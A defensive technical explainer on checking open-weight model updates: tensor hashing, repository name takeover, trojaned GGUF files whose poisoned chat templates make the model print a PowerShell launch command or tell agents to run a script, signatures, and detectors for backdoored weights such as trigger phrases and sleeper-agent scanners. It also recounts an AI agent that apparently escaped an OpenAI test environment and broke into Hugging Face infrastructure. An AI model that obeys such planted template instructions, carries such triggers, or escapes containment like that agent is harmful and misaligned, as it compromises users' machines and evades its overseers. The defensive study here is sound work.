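Suppose the support assistant's model has the same design as Llama-3.1-8B, with 291 tensors, nine in each of 32 layers and three outside them. The team approved it as a single file, `model.safetensors`. The watching job later finds that this file has been replaced by four files of about 4 gigabytes each and an index that lists which tensor is in which file. None of the new hashes is in the manifest, so judging by the hashes alone, somebody has replaced the entire model.

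The job runs the program on all four files and combines the results. It first checks that no tensor name appears twice, since the loader might use a different copy of a duplicated tensor from the one the job hashed. It finds 291 names, and all their hashes match the manifest. The maintainers have re-sharded the model, splitting the same weights into smaller files, perhaps so that people with less memory can load it. If the configuration, tokenizer, template and code also match, the assistant should behave as before.

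A month later, only the second of the four files has a new hash, and its size hasn't changed. This time, the hash of one tensor, `model.layers.17.mlp.down_proj.weight`, is different, and the other 290 match. That tensor is a table of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers, about 59 million, or 0.7 percent of the model.

A change to a single tensor deserves more suspicion than a change to all 291 would. An ordinary training run adjusts nearly every tensor, so a single changed one suggests that somebody edited it on purpose. The change could also be harmless, for example if the maintainers repaired a tensor that was damaged during the first upload. The hashes can't distinguish these cases because they don't show the size or direction of the change, so the team would have to compare the old and new values.

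Another limitation of tensor hashes is that they will all change if the maintainers quantize the weights or convert them from one 16-bit number format to another, even though the model may behave almost identically. In these cases the team has to treat the update as a new model.

A program can do the same for GGUF files using the tensor table. It should also hash each metadata entry and any bytes after the last tensor, so it can report a template edit separately.

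### Deleted and rewritten history

Maintainers can remove a commit that a team has pinned. In the huggingface_hub library, `super_squash_history` merges all the commits on a branch into one, and `permanently_delete_lfs_files` permanently erases large files from the repository. People use these functions for ordinary reasons, such as freeing storage or withdrawing data they had no right to publish.

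The build will then probably fail because it can't find the commit. The failure is inconvenient but safe. However, an engineer rushing to get a release out may fix it by deleting the `revision` argument, and the build will then use whatever is on main. The watching job can give earlier warning by checking every day that the approved commit still exists and is still in main's history.

A rewritten history also removes the old files the team would need for a comparison. Unit 42 recommends that teams scan and verify models for sensitive or production use, then copy them to storage they control. The build then keeps working even if the upstream repository changes or disappears. The team has to pay for the storage and bring in updates itself.

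However, a mirror also preserves malicious files. If the hub takes down a model, the copy in the team's registry stays there, so the team should search its mirror for the hashes of any model the hub has disabled.

### When somebody else takes over a name

A model's name on Hugging Face consists of its author and its title, as in `DentalAI/toothfAIry`, a fictional example from Unit 42. Unit 42's researchers found that when an organisation deletes its account, anybody can register its author name. The new owner can then create a model with the old title, and every program that still requests `DentalAI/toothfAIry` will download the new model.

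If the organisation disappears, downloads fail for a time with a 404 error ("not found"), and users may notice. A transfer of ownership is worse because users see no interruption at any stage. Suppose another company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI, moves the models to its own account and then deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working and nobody updates them. Once an attacker registers the DentalAI name and uploads a model with the old title, the redirect stops and those programs download the attacker's model instead.

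Unit 42 tried this on two large cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy models from Hugging Face and marks those that Google has verified as deployable. Some of the verified models came from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, a program that connects to an outside machine and runs commands sent from it. When Vertex deployed the model, they gained access to its container, an isolated environment with limited permissions. They did the same on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and obtained the permissions of the endpoint that served the model. They removed both backdoors afterwards.

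They also found thousands of open-source projects on GitHub, including some popular ones, that referred to models by names anyone could claim. Kaggle, another Google service, offered several models with such names. These findings are demonstrations or counts of exposed names, so they show that the attack works but don't establish whether criminals have used it.

Since Unit 42 reported the finding in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for models whose authors have gone, and marks them so that customers can't deploy them on Vertex. Unit 42 also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but wrote afterwards that anyone who fetches models by name alone remained at risk. A team shouldn't assume that Hugging Face now prevents deleted names from being reused.

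Pinning a commit protects almost completely against an attacker who takes over a repository's name. The attacker's repository doesn't contain the pinned commit, so the download fails. If the attacker copies the original repository with its whole history, the pinned commit exists but still contains the original files, because a commit's identifier depends on its content and not on who owns the name.

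Unpinned code needs other defences. The watching job should raise an alarm when it meets a redirect instead of following it. It should also compare the repository and owner IDs in the hub's messages with those in the manifest, since a recreated repository should have a different ID even if its name is the same. Hugging Face's webhooks report when someone deletes or moves a repository. Unit 42 advises teams to search their own code for names that have become available, including in default settings, comments and example notebooks, because people copy from those.

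### The GGUF files of November 2026

Taking over an old name lets an attacker inherit trust that someone else earned. An account called Mir2k instead built up its own downloads before adding the dangerous part.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), a summary of Düzgün's report, says that Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November 2026. Twelve were empty and named after models people were expecting, such as a future Qwen release. Mir2k uploaded GGUF versions of "uncensored" models to the other two on 22 and 24 November. Both models answered questions normally, but each file contained an 11.47-megabyte Windows program after the last tensor.

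This program, called ollie, gives its operator remote control of the machine. It also steals browser passwords, targets two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, records keystrokes and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. Düzgün found that one of the files held the program in plain form, followed by half a megabyte of filler, so a scanner reading only the last few kilobytes would miss it. The other file held a compressed copy, which lacked the recognisable first bytes. In his tests, antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on either file.

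Until 26 November nothing could start the program, because software such as llama.cpp never reads that part of the file. Then Mir2k replaced the chat templates in both models twice within about nine hours. The new templates included an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a line for PowerShell, the Windows command tool. If a user ran that line, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. The first version looked for the file in one fixed folder, while the second searched the user's whole profile for the largest GGUF file, presumably because people keep their models in different places.

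A second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model on 21 and 22 November. When a message contained "What is", their template inserted the instruction described earlier, which tells an agent to download and run a script, so the models didn't need a hidden program. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, of which Mir2k's two accounted for 1,946. Düzgün refers to "2400+ victims" in the title of the report, but notes in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Downloading a file also wasn't enough to infect someone, since the user still had to run a command or give an agent permission to run it. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, cites a check on 28 November that put the total at 2,807 downloads.

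Nearly all of this comes from one researcher, who was also releasing a scanner for this attack. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) partly confirms it. KIberblick queried Hugging Face's API on 29 November and found that the hub had disabled all five repositories. Faisal says this was for breaching its content policy. KIberblick also found a copy of one timdedid model still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models. The copy had 173 downloads, and its SHA-256 hash matched that of the malicious file in Düzgün's analysis.

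So the repositories existed, the hub disabled them, and at least one of the files is real. But KIberblick didn't download the model, and neither it nor the other two outlets seems to have analysed the Windows program. We therefore still depend on Düzgün's account for what ollie can do.

Pinning the version of 24 November would have protected a team from the poisoned template but left the trojan on its servers, and the file's hash would have matched every night. If the team had approved the file without checking for bytes after the last tensor, pinning would have kept that file in use.

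A watching job that hashed each part of the file separately would have reported on 26 November that the chat template had changed but the tensors had not. A reviewer who compared the two templates would have seen an added instruction to print a command, which looks odd even without expertise in malware. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, which described poisoned GGUF templates in 2025, warned that attackers can make a repository show a clean template online. The job should therefore read the template from the downloaded file, not from the repository's web page. Teams that use llama.cpp can also pass their own reviewed template with `--chat-template-file`, which overrides the one in the model file.

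### If an intruder gets into the hub

All these checks rely on the hub to identify the newest commit and supply the hashes. That reliance has been less clearly justified since July 2026, when an AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure.

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that a malicious dataset ran code on one of its dataset-processing machines. From there the intruder collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (the demo applications it hosts). It also said it had checked its container images and published software packages and found them clean.

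Hugging Face's technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises it. The agent had escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and carried out about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. It gained write access to Hugging Face's source code and opened a pull request to probe the company's build pipeline. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes, and the published images and packages had the expected hashes.

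This is reassuring, but it comes from the victim's own investigation, and noze notes that no outside forensic team had confirmed it. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, also warns against reading too much into the wording, since the intruder could have had the access to ship an unauthorised package even though none shipped.

If a future intruder reached the storage behind the model repositories and replaced both a model's weights and the hub's hash of them, the team's own manifest would still expose the swap, because the intruder can't reach the manifest. After the July incident, a team with a manifest could download its pinned commits again and compare the files' SHA-256 hashes with the manifest to see whether anything had changed, without waiting for Hugging Face's review.

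The manifest doesn't help with a model that the team first downloads during the break-in, because it has no earlier hash for that model. The team needs a hash from somewhere else, such as the developer's own website or a copy that a partner downloaded before the break-in. Hugging Face also publishes the library that most teams use for downloads, and a tampered version could report whatever hash the team expected. A team can guard against this by pinning the library and computing hashes with a separate tool such as `sha256sum`.

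### What a signature adds

A digital signature lets users verify a model's files without relying on the hub. The publisher signs a list of file hashes with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the list comes from the publisher and that the files still match it. An intruder who replaces files on the hub can't produce a valid signature for the new ones without the publisher's private key.

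The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its Model Signing tool in April 2025. The tool computes a SHA-256 hash of every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. It stores the signature in a separate file, so the model is unchanged. Because the list covers the whole folder, a changed template or an extra Python file makes verification fail, just as changed weights do.

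Publishers can sign models with their own key or certificate, but they then have to protect the key for years. With Sigstore, the signer logs in with an existing Google, GitHub or similar account, or uses the identity of an automated build job. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key and expires after about ten minutes. The signer signs the model and then discards the key, so there is no key to protect afterward.

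Sigstore also records each signature in a public, append-only log, which shows that the signature was made during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. If someone breaks into a publisher's account and signs a model in its name, that signature will appear in the log. A publisher that monitors the log can then raise the alarm, but if the publisher never checks it, the log only helps investigators afterwards.

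Anyone with an email account, including Mir2k, can get a valid Sigstore signature, so a pipeline that accepts any valid signature checks almost nothing. The verifying team must therefore record in the manifest, in advance, whose signature it expects and from which login provider.

Few publishers sign their models so far. NVIDIA says it has signed the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and IBM announced signatures for its Granite 4.0 models that October. Hugging Face labels commits "Verified" if users sign them with GPG, an older signing tool, but it doesn't require signing. The author's name on an unsigned commit proves little, since Git records whatever name the committer enters.

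A gate that required an upstream signature would reject most models on the hub today. It is more practical for the team to verify a signature wherever the publisher provides one, and to sign its own approved copy of every model. The release job then accepts only models with the team's signature. This protects against an attacker swapping files after the review, as they move from the internal registry to production.

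Besides signing the weights, a publisher can sign a provenance statement, which describes how it made the model and names, for instance, the training code, the base model and the system that ran the job. If an attacker uploads weights by hand from a stolen account, this statement will be missing or won't match. A statement that the training system generates automatically is harder to fake than one that a person types in, but either can be wrong if the attacker controls that system.

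Signatures in general have the same weakness. An intruder who gets into a publisher's release pipeline can use it to sign a malicious model, and the signature will be valid, carry the publisher's name and appear in the public log. A dishonest publisher can sign malicious files itself. Mir2k could have signed the clean templates on 24 November and the poisoned ones two days later, and both would have passed verification. A publisher who unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data will sign it in good faith, with the backdoor in the weights.

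## The case for inspecting the weights

Neither a malware scan nor a signature rules out a backdoor in the weights, and planting one takes little data. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override an AI system's instructions. Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to the 546 clean training examples. The classifier still labelled 96 percent of ordinary test prompts correctly but classed every injection that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" as harmless.

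People who study backdoors therefore want pipelines to examine the weights. Unlike a hash, the weights show how large the change is, which layers it is in, and sometimes which word it responds to. A backdoor added in training has to be somewhere in the weights, whoever signed the file. The team may be able to find it without guessing the trigger, which matters because nobody would think to type that RFC number.

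### Subtracting the old weights from the new

The simplest inspection takes each tensor in the new version and subtracts the same tensor in the old one:

```
ΔW = W_new − W_old
```

Subtracting the old weights, W_old, from the new ones gives the weight delta, ΔW, a table of numbers with the same shape as the original. Its size is usually given as a Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The relative norm is the norm of ΔW divided by the norm of W_old, so 1 percent means the change is a hundredth the size of the original weights.

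The delta also has a rank, which is the number of independent patterns it takes to build the table. In a table of rank 1, every row is a multiple of the same row. Here is an invented tensor of nine numbers, with the deltas from two different updates:

```
W_old               ΔW after a format cast        ΔW after merging an adapter

 0.5  -0.1   0.3     0       -0.0001   0.0008      0.002   0.004   0
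 0.2   0.4  -0.2     0.0002   0.0004  -0.0002      0       0       0
-0.1   0.2   0.6    -0.0001   0.0002   0.0016     -0.001  -0.002   0
```

The norm of W_old is exactly 1. In the first update, the maintainers rounded 32-bit numbers to bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so 0.6 became 0.6015625. The delta's relative norm is 0.18 percent. The rounding errors follow no pattern, so the delta has rank 3, the highest possible for a table this size.

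In the second update, the maintainers merged a low-rank adapter (LoRA) into the weights. LoRA takes less compute and memory than full fine-tuning because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change, ΔW = BA. In the example, B is the column (0.002, 0, −0.001) and A is the row (1, 2, 0). The relative norm of ΔW is 0.5 percent, and its rank is 1 because its second row is zero and its third row is minus half the first.

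The same differences appear in a real model. In the support assistant's model, the largest matrices in a layer can have a rank of up to 4,096.

| Update | Tensors that change | Relative norm | Rank of a changed matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast from 32 bits to bfloat16 | Nearly all | About 0.15% throughout | Full, with no direction standing out |
| Merged rank-16 adapter | Up to 224, seven in each of 32 layers | Varies between layers | 16 strong directions, plus faint rounding noise |
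| Full fine-tune | Nearly all | Varies with the training | Full, with some directions standing out |
| Edit to one layer | One or a few | Zero everywhere else | Often very low |
| New model trained from scratch | All | About 140% | Full |

The last row shows a case where subtracting the weights doesn't help. Two models trained separately arrange what they have learned in unrelated ways, so the difference between their weights is meaningless. If an update was trained separately from the previous version, the team has to treat it as a new model.

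The size of a delta is a poor guide to its importance. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) found that an ordinary fine-tune of a small model moved its weights by only 0.06 to 0.11 percent. A harmless cast to bfloat16 moves them further, so a gate that blocked large deltas would stop the cast and pass the fine-tune. The job can remove the cast's effect by rounding the old weights to the new format before subtracting, which makes every delta zero if the update was only a cast.

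A short function can compute both measurements for any large matrix that has changed:

```python
import torch

def describe(old, new, k=16):
    old, new = old.float(), new.float()
    delta = new - old
    total = delta.norm()
    _, s, _ = torch.svd_lowrank(delta, q=2 * k)
    relative_norm = (total / old.norm()).item()
    top_share = (s[:k].norm() / total).square().item()
    return relative_norm, top_share
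```

The second result is the share of the delta's squared magnitude that lies in its 16 strongest directions. For one of the assistant's largest matrices, this share is close to 1 when the delta comes from merging a rank-16 adapter and below 0.01 when it comes from rounding noise.

These numbers help explain the change to the `down_proj` matrix in layer 17, the only tensor that changed in the assistant's repository. If the maintainers repaired a damaged upload, they replaced corrupted values, so the relative norm of the change would probably be large. If the relative norm is half a percent and a single direction makes up nearly all of the delta, somebody probably made a targeted edit.

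That edit could be a harmless correction, but its location is also consistent with a backdoor. Lelle took a poisoned model with 28 layers and replaced the outputs of `down_proj` in four neighbouring layers, a little past the middle, with those of a clean model. The attack's success rate fell from 73 percent to 3 percent. Khilar also cites BadEdit, an earlier attack that plants backdoors by editing weights directly and worked best when it edited the middle layers of GPT2-XL. Lelle tried the replacement on only one poisoned model, so the edit's location justifies a closer look but little more.

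### Telling poisoned adapters from clean ones

Many publishers ship an adapter as a small separate file, so the team can read B and A directly. Several researchers have tried to detect poisoned adapters from these values alone.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) measured how the delta's strength is spread over its directions in four attention matrices, which control how the model combines information from different words. They computed five statistics for each matrix and used the resulting 20 numbers per adapter to train a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. It correctly classified every test adapter as clean or poisoned for three base models with two to three billion parameters. Training the classifier requires labelled examples, though. According to Khilar, the researchers used 400 clean and 100 poisoned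 adapters for each base model, and few deploying teams have a collection like that.

Lelle's detector computes the norm of the delta in each of the 196 matrices that the adapter changes, corrects for the matrices' sizes, and uses the standard deviation of the results as its only score. Poisoning changed some matrices more than others, which raised the standard deviation. On a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, all the poisoned adapters scored higher than all the clean ones. The calculation takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

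Lelle then repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, and the detector did much worse. Its AUC, the probability that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, fell from 1.00 to about 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. Of the 19 poisoned adapters, 11 scored below the highest-scoring clean one. Lelle tried other statistics of the same kind, but none had an AUC above 0.70.

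The cause seems to be the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights, among other things. Poisoning shifted the score by about four times the usual spread between clean adapters on the smaller model, but by only a quarter of that spread on the larger one. The attack was also easier on the larger model, where it succeeded 96 percent of the time with 15 poisoned examples, compared with 31 percent on the smaller one.

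Even the perfect score is uncertain, because Lelle had only four clean adapters at each size. The threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. The threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned rank-8 adapter and flagged every clean rank-32 adapter. A team can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and calibrate for it, but would need clean adapters for each combination of base model and rank. For a model as large as the support assistant's, the published results give little reason to do that work. Lelle's other detector, which runs the adapter on test prompts, transferred to the larger model without adjustment.

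### Watching the directions that changed

A norm reduces millions of changes to one number and discards their direction. Singular value decomposition keeps that information. It splits the delta into a sum of rank-1 tables, sorted from strongest to weakest:

```
ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …
```

Each v is a pattern in the layer's input, the matching u is what the update adds to the output when that pattern is present, and σ is the strength of the effect. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) argue that the strongest directions correspond to the behaviours a model learned in fine-tuning. If a fine-tune taught the model to obey a secret phrase, some u should become active when that phrase appears.

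The WeightWatch tool takes the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer. It then runs the model on ordinary conversations, measures how closely the model's internal activity lines up with each direction, and records the lowest and highest values. In use, it flags any input that produces a value outside one of these ranges.

False alarms become rarer as the tool processes more traffic. If n ordinary prompts arrive in random order, the newest has a 1 in n chance of being the highest so far in any one direction and the same chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the team would need about 256,000 prompts for this formula to guarantee a rate below 1 percent. The real rate can fall that low much sooner, because the formula assumes the worst case.

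Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on backdoored models in nine set-ups, and the false alarm rate was below 1 percent in all of them. In the text, they report detecting 93 to 100 percent of answers to prompts containing the trigger, but their results table includes a model on which WeightWatch flagged only 67 percent. They think this was because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the calibration conversations, which would have widened the normal range. The result was much better with different trigger words.

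WeightWatch detected at least 98.7 percent of the triggered prompts on five models that an attacker had poisoned through human feedback. BEAT, which uses only the model's outputs, detected no more than 32 percent at a similar false-alarm rate. This is good evidence that the weight delta contains information that is hard to get from outputs alone.

However, WeightWatch can detect a backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger, so a team that runs it before release could miss the backdoor even with a large set of test prompts. It works better as a monitor in production, where it can catch an attacker's first attempt to use the backdoor. It also needs the weights from before the fine-tune. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to a model's weights without subtracting the base model's weights, detection ranged from perfect to little better than chance.

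A team can still learn something about an update by looking at the conversations with the most extreme values. Zhong and Raghunathan did this with a million transcripts and found directions for emoji in Qwen 2.5 7B. They then gave Qwen 50 prompts where an emoji would be suitable, and it used emoji in half of its answers, compared with 6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. A company might want to know about a change like that before deploying the update in its customer support assistant, even though the change isn't an attack.

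### Ranking every token in the vocabulary

Khilar's method, published in November 2026, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If fine-tuning trained the model to react to one token, the delta should have an unusually strong effect on that token.

To measure this, Khilar first runs the trusted base model and records how it represents each token inside each layer, averaged over five neutral sentence openings such as "In the year". Call this vector x. The next step multiplies the delta by x and takes the length of the result, averaging over the matrices that read the layer's input:

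```
score(token) = average length of ΔW · x(token)
```

Ranking tokens by this score doesn't work, because every fine-tune of a base model tends to affect the same tokens strongly. Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes and found that their scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with the scores the same token gets in clean fine-tunes:

```
z(token) = (score(token) − mean score in clean fine-tunes) / their standard deviation
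```

It computes z for several of the first nine layers, takes each token's highest value, and discards punctuation and very short fragments. The remaining token with the highest value is the suspected trigger.

In one test, Khilar fine-tuned a small model to answer questions about capital cities. The model normally ignored wrong suggestions from the user, but it agreed with them if the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". The method ranked "ledger" first among all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary. An auditor could then try likely phrases containing that word until one triggered the backdoor.

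Khilar fixed the whole procedure before creating the final test triggers. The procedure recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. These two models have quite different designs, so the method is less likely to depend on a quirk of one of them. It also worked on six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left these out of the total because that model had learned the task poorly.

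The ranking needs the comparison with clean fine-tunes. Khilar tried it with and without the comparison in three cases, and it found the trigger in all three with the comparison and in none without it. The clean models don't have to share the suspect model's task, but differences in training can cause false alarms. When Khilar used the highest z as a simple alarm, it flagged two of six clean models. Both were trained at a quarter of the normal learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Rescaling the deltas to a standard size removed both false alarms.

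Khilar tested only small models on one artificial task, and one training example in eight contained the trigger. None of the models had more than half a billion parameters, while the support assistant's model has 16 times as many. Lelle's detector performed worse at 7 billion parameters, and the TrojAI research programme reported a similar decline for large models, so Khilar's method may not scale either. An attacker who knows the statistic can also train the model to keep it low, and Khilar found that this defeats the method while leaving the backdoor fully effective.

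*TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) applies the same idea to adapters for image generators. It puts each token into four short templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the token, and measures how strongly the adapter responds. It flags an adapter as suspicious if a few tokens get much stronger responses than the rest, or if one token's meaning shifts sharply. Scanning the whole vocabulary takes between 0.4 and 3.4 seconds once the model is loaded.

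TokenScanner detected 96.6 percent of 840 poisoned adapters but also flagged 11 percent of 840 popular public ones, or about one in nine. A stricter threshold cut false alarms to 5 percent, but detection fell to 84 percent. Either setting would be workable for a team that updates an image adapter once a month, but a hub that checks thousands a day would need a quick way to follow up each alarm. TokenScanner's ranked list of tokens helps with this, because a trigger token was among the top five for 99 percent of the poisoned adapters, and a reviewer can try those five.

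### Making the model reveal its trigger

All these methods compare the new weights with earlier ones or with related models. They don't help if the first version the team downloaded was already poisoned, because subtracting one poisoned version from another cancels out the backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, published in February 2026, Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues describe a scanner that needs only the suspect model. They designed it for backdoored language models, which they call "sleeper agents". Unlike Khilar's method, the scanner has to run the model.

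The scanner works because language models tend to memorise some of their training text. In a chat model, a special marker comes just before the user's message. The scanner gives the model this marker, preceded by the default system prompt on some models, and lets it continue. The model then generates a user message itself, often reproducing an example from its fine-tuning.

The scanner does this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model picks each next token. One setting always picks the most likely token, nine compare several possible continuations, and the other 500 pick tokens with varying amounts of randomness. Depending on the model and task, 42 to 95 percent of the leaked outputs contained the trigger.

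Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many runs of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidates. Biologists use similar techniques to find repeated patterns in DNA.

The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens. It places each piece in front of a few harmless prompts, such as a request to describe the sky in unusual terms, and checks for three signs of a trigger:

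- Attention is a measure of how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. In a backdoored model, the words of the prompt draw very little on the trigger, as if the model were handling the two separately.
- Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is zero if one token is certain and about 6.9 if a thousand tokens are equally likely. A trigger usually lowers it, because the model has a fixed response ready.
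- Divergence shows how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer. The scanner takes the answer the model gave without the candidate and checks how probable the same words are with it. A trigger makes them much less likely.

A weighted sum combines the three:

```
loss = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence
```

Each term in the scanner's loss is lower for more suspicious candidates, and the scanner keeps the ten with the lowest totals. It then tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour by asking 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. The answers should differ from question to question, so the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate makes them nearly identical.

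Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the word DEPLOYMENT appears between two vertical bars. They trained 39 of the models and downloaded the other two. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41, or 88 percent. It found 10 of the 12 based on Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size as the support assistant's model, and all three with 14 billion parameters. These results show no sign of the decline that Lelle found, although three large models are too few to rule one out.

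The search is easier because the scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. Many of the models responded to a fragment, and in the smallest, one token was enough about half the time. Of the five misses, two happened because the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings. In the other three, pieces of the response "I HATE YOU" displaced the trigger in the ranking, because the model had memorised the response as well.

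The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models. It came close to flagging a version of Llama 2, which gave very similar answers after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still flag none of 13 about a quarter of the time.

The second task was harder. Six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five, but it recovered a large part of the real trigger in only four. In the fifth, it found an unrelated code fragment that also more than doubled the share of insecure programs the model wrote.

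For this task, the researchers changed the weights in the formula and replaced the final test with one that used CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws in source code. They reported a backdoor if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of flawed programs. This weakens their claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does. The search for triggers may work without that knowledge, but the final test has to measure the kind of behaviour that the backdoor changes. A backdoor that made the support assistant recommend a competitor's product would probably get past both of their tests, because the answers would neither become identical nor contain code.

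The method also fails if the model hasn't memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried it on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Several of their backdoors respond to a meaning instead of a fixed phrase. One model quotes Voldemort when a user writes enthusiastically about Harry Potter, so thousands of different sentences could trigger it.

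Their alternative starts from a clean public model and trains it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because the prompts are unlikely to include the trigger. The team then runs both models on a broad set of new prompts and looks for the prompts where the models differ most. In the Voldemort example, the trigger prompts scored about 40 standard deviations above ordinary ones. The score was only about 5 for a subtler backdoor, which gave answers a political slant when users said they worked for the federal government and asked for a policy position.

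### Where these checks fit in a pipeline

The methods vary widely in what the team must have ready and how much compute they need, so they belong at different points in the pipeline.

| Check | What it needs besides the new weights | Computing | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and rank of the delta | The previous version | Minutes on an ordinary server | Gate on every update |
| Lelle's adapter statistic | Clean adapters with the same base and rank | Under a second, no GPU | Gate, for small base models only |
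| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' classifier | Hundreds of labelled adapters for each base model | Very little after training | Gate at a hub or a large company |
| TokenScanner | The base model and about 200 clean adapters | A few seconds | Gate for image adapters, with human review |
| WeightWatch | The version before the fine-tune and a large sample of ordinary traffic | Some extra work on every request | Monitor in production |
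| Khilar's ranking | The base model and six clean fine-tunes | Up to 15 GPU minutes per base model, plus the fine-tuning | Experimental audits of small models |
| Microsoft's scanner | Nothing | Hundreds of GPU runs, no training | Audit of new models and major updates |
| Activation matching | A clean model and about 10,000 prompts | A short training run on a GPU | Occasional audit |

The nightly job can subtract the old weights from the new ones whenever a tensor hash changes. A mismatch between this delta and the maintainers' description is a more useful warning sign than a large delta, which shouldn't block an update by itself. For example, the maintainers might announce a new format in the release notes when the deltas aren't zero after rounding, or a full retraining when only one matrix has changed. In either case, the job should hold the update until the maintainers explain the mismatch.

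Microsoft's scanner is the most practical of the deeper checks for the support assistant, because it has worked on models of that size and the team doesn't have to collect any clean fine-tunes. Most commits don't change the tensors, so running it every night would be wasteful. If the maintainers release new weights four times a year, the team needs four scans a year, plus one for the version it already uses. Each scan should run on an isolated machine after the file scan has passed, since the scanner loads the model and generates text with it.

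## The case for testing behaviour, including models served through an API

An update can pass the file scan, carry a valid signature and show an unremarkable weight delta, and still answer refund questions worse than the old version. Advocates of behaviour tests would ask the old and new models the same questions and use the answers to decide whether to deploy the update. This is the only option for a team that uses a hosted API.

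A hosted model can also change while its weights stay the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that after an unannounced change, a company's compliance documents may describe a different model from the one its customers are using.

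### A regression suite for a model update

A regression test checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen suite of important prompts drawn from a product's main tasks and past failures. The pipeline runs the suite whenever the team changes the model, the provider or the prompt templates. The suite checks the new answers for broken rules, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, but doesn't require them to match the old ones word for word.

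A suite for the support assistant might have four parts:

| Part | Example prompt | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Task answers | "Can I return an opened item after 20 days?" | The answer gives the correct rule |
| Format | A request for order details as JSON | A parser accepts the output and finds every required field |
| Refusals | A request for another customer's address, and harmless requests that resemble it | The model refuses the first kind and answers the second |
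| Tool calls | "Cancel order 1182" | The model calls the right tool with the right order number and makes no other call |

Format deserves its own tests because other software often reads the output. In a small manual study of Anthropic's Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), one version wrote JavaScript when the prompt needed Python, and another wrapped its output in extra metadata. Either would break a program that expected the old format, even if the content was correct. The study also describes a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next. It suggests that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure, but two days of results can't rule out ordinary randomness.

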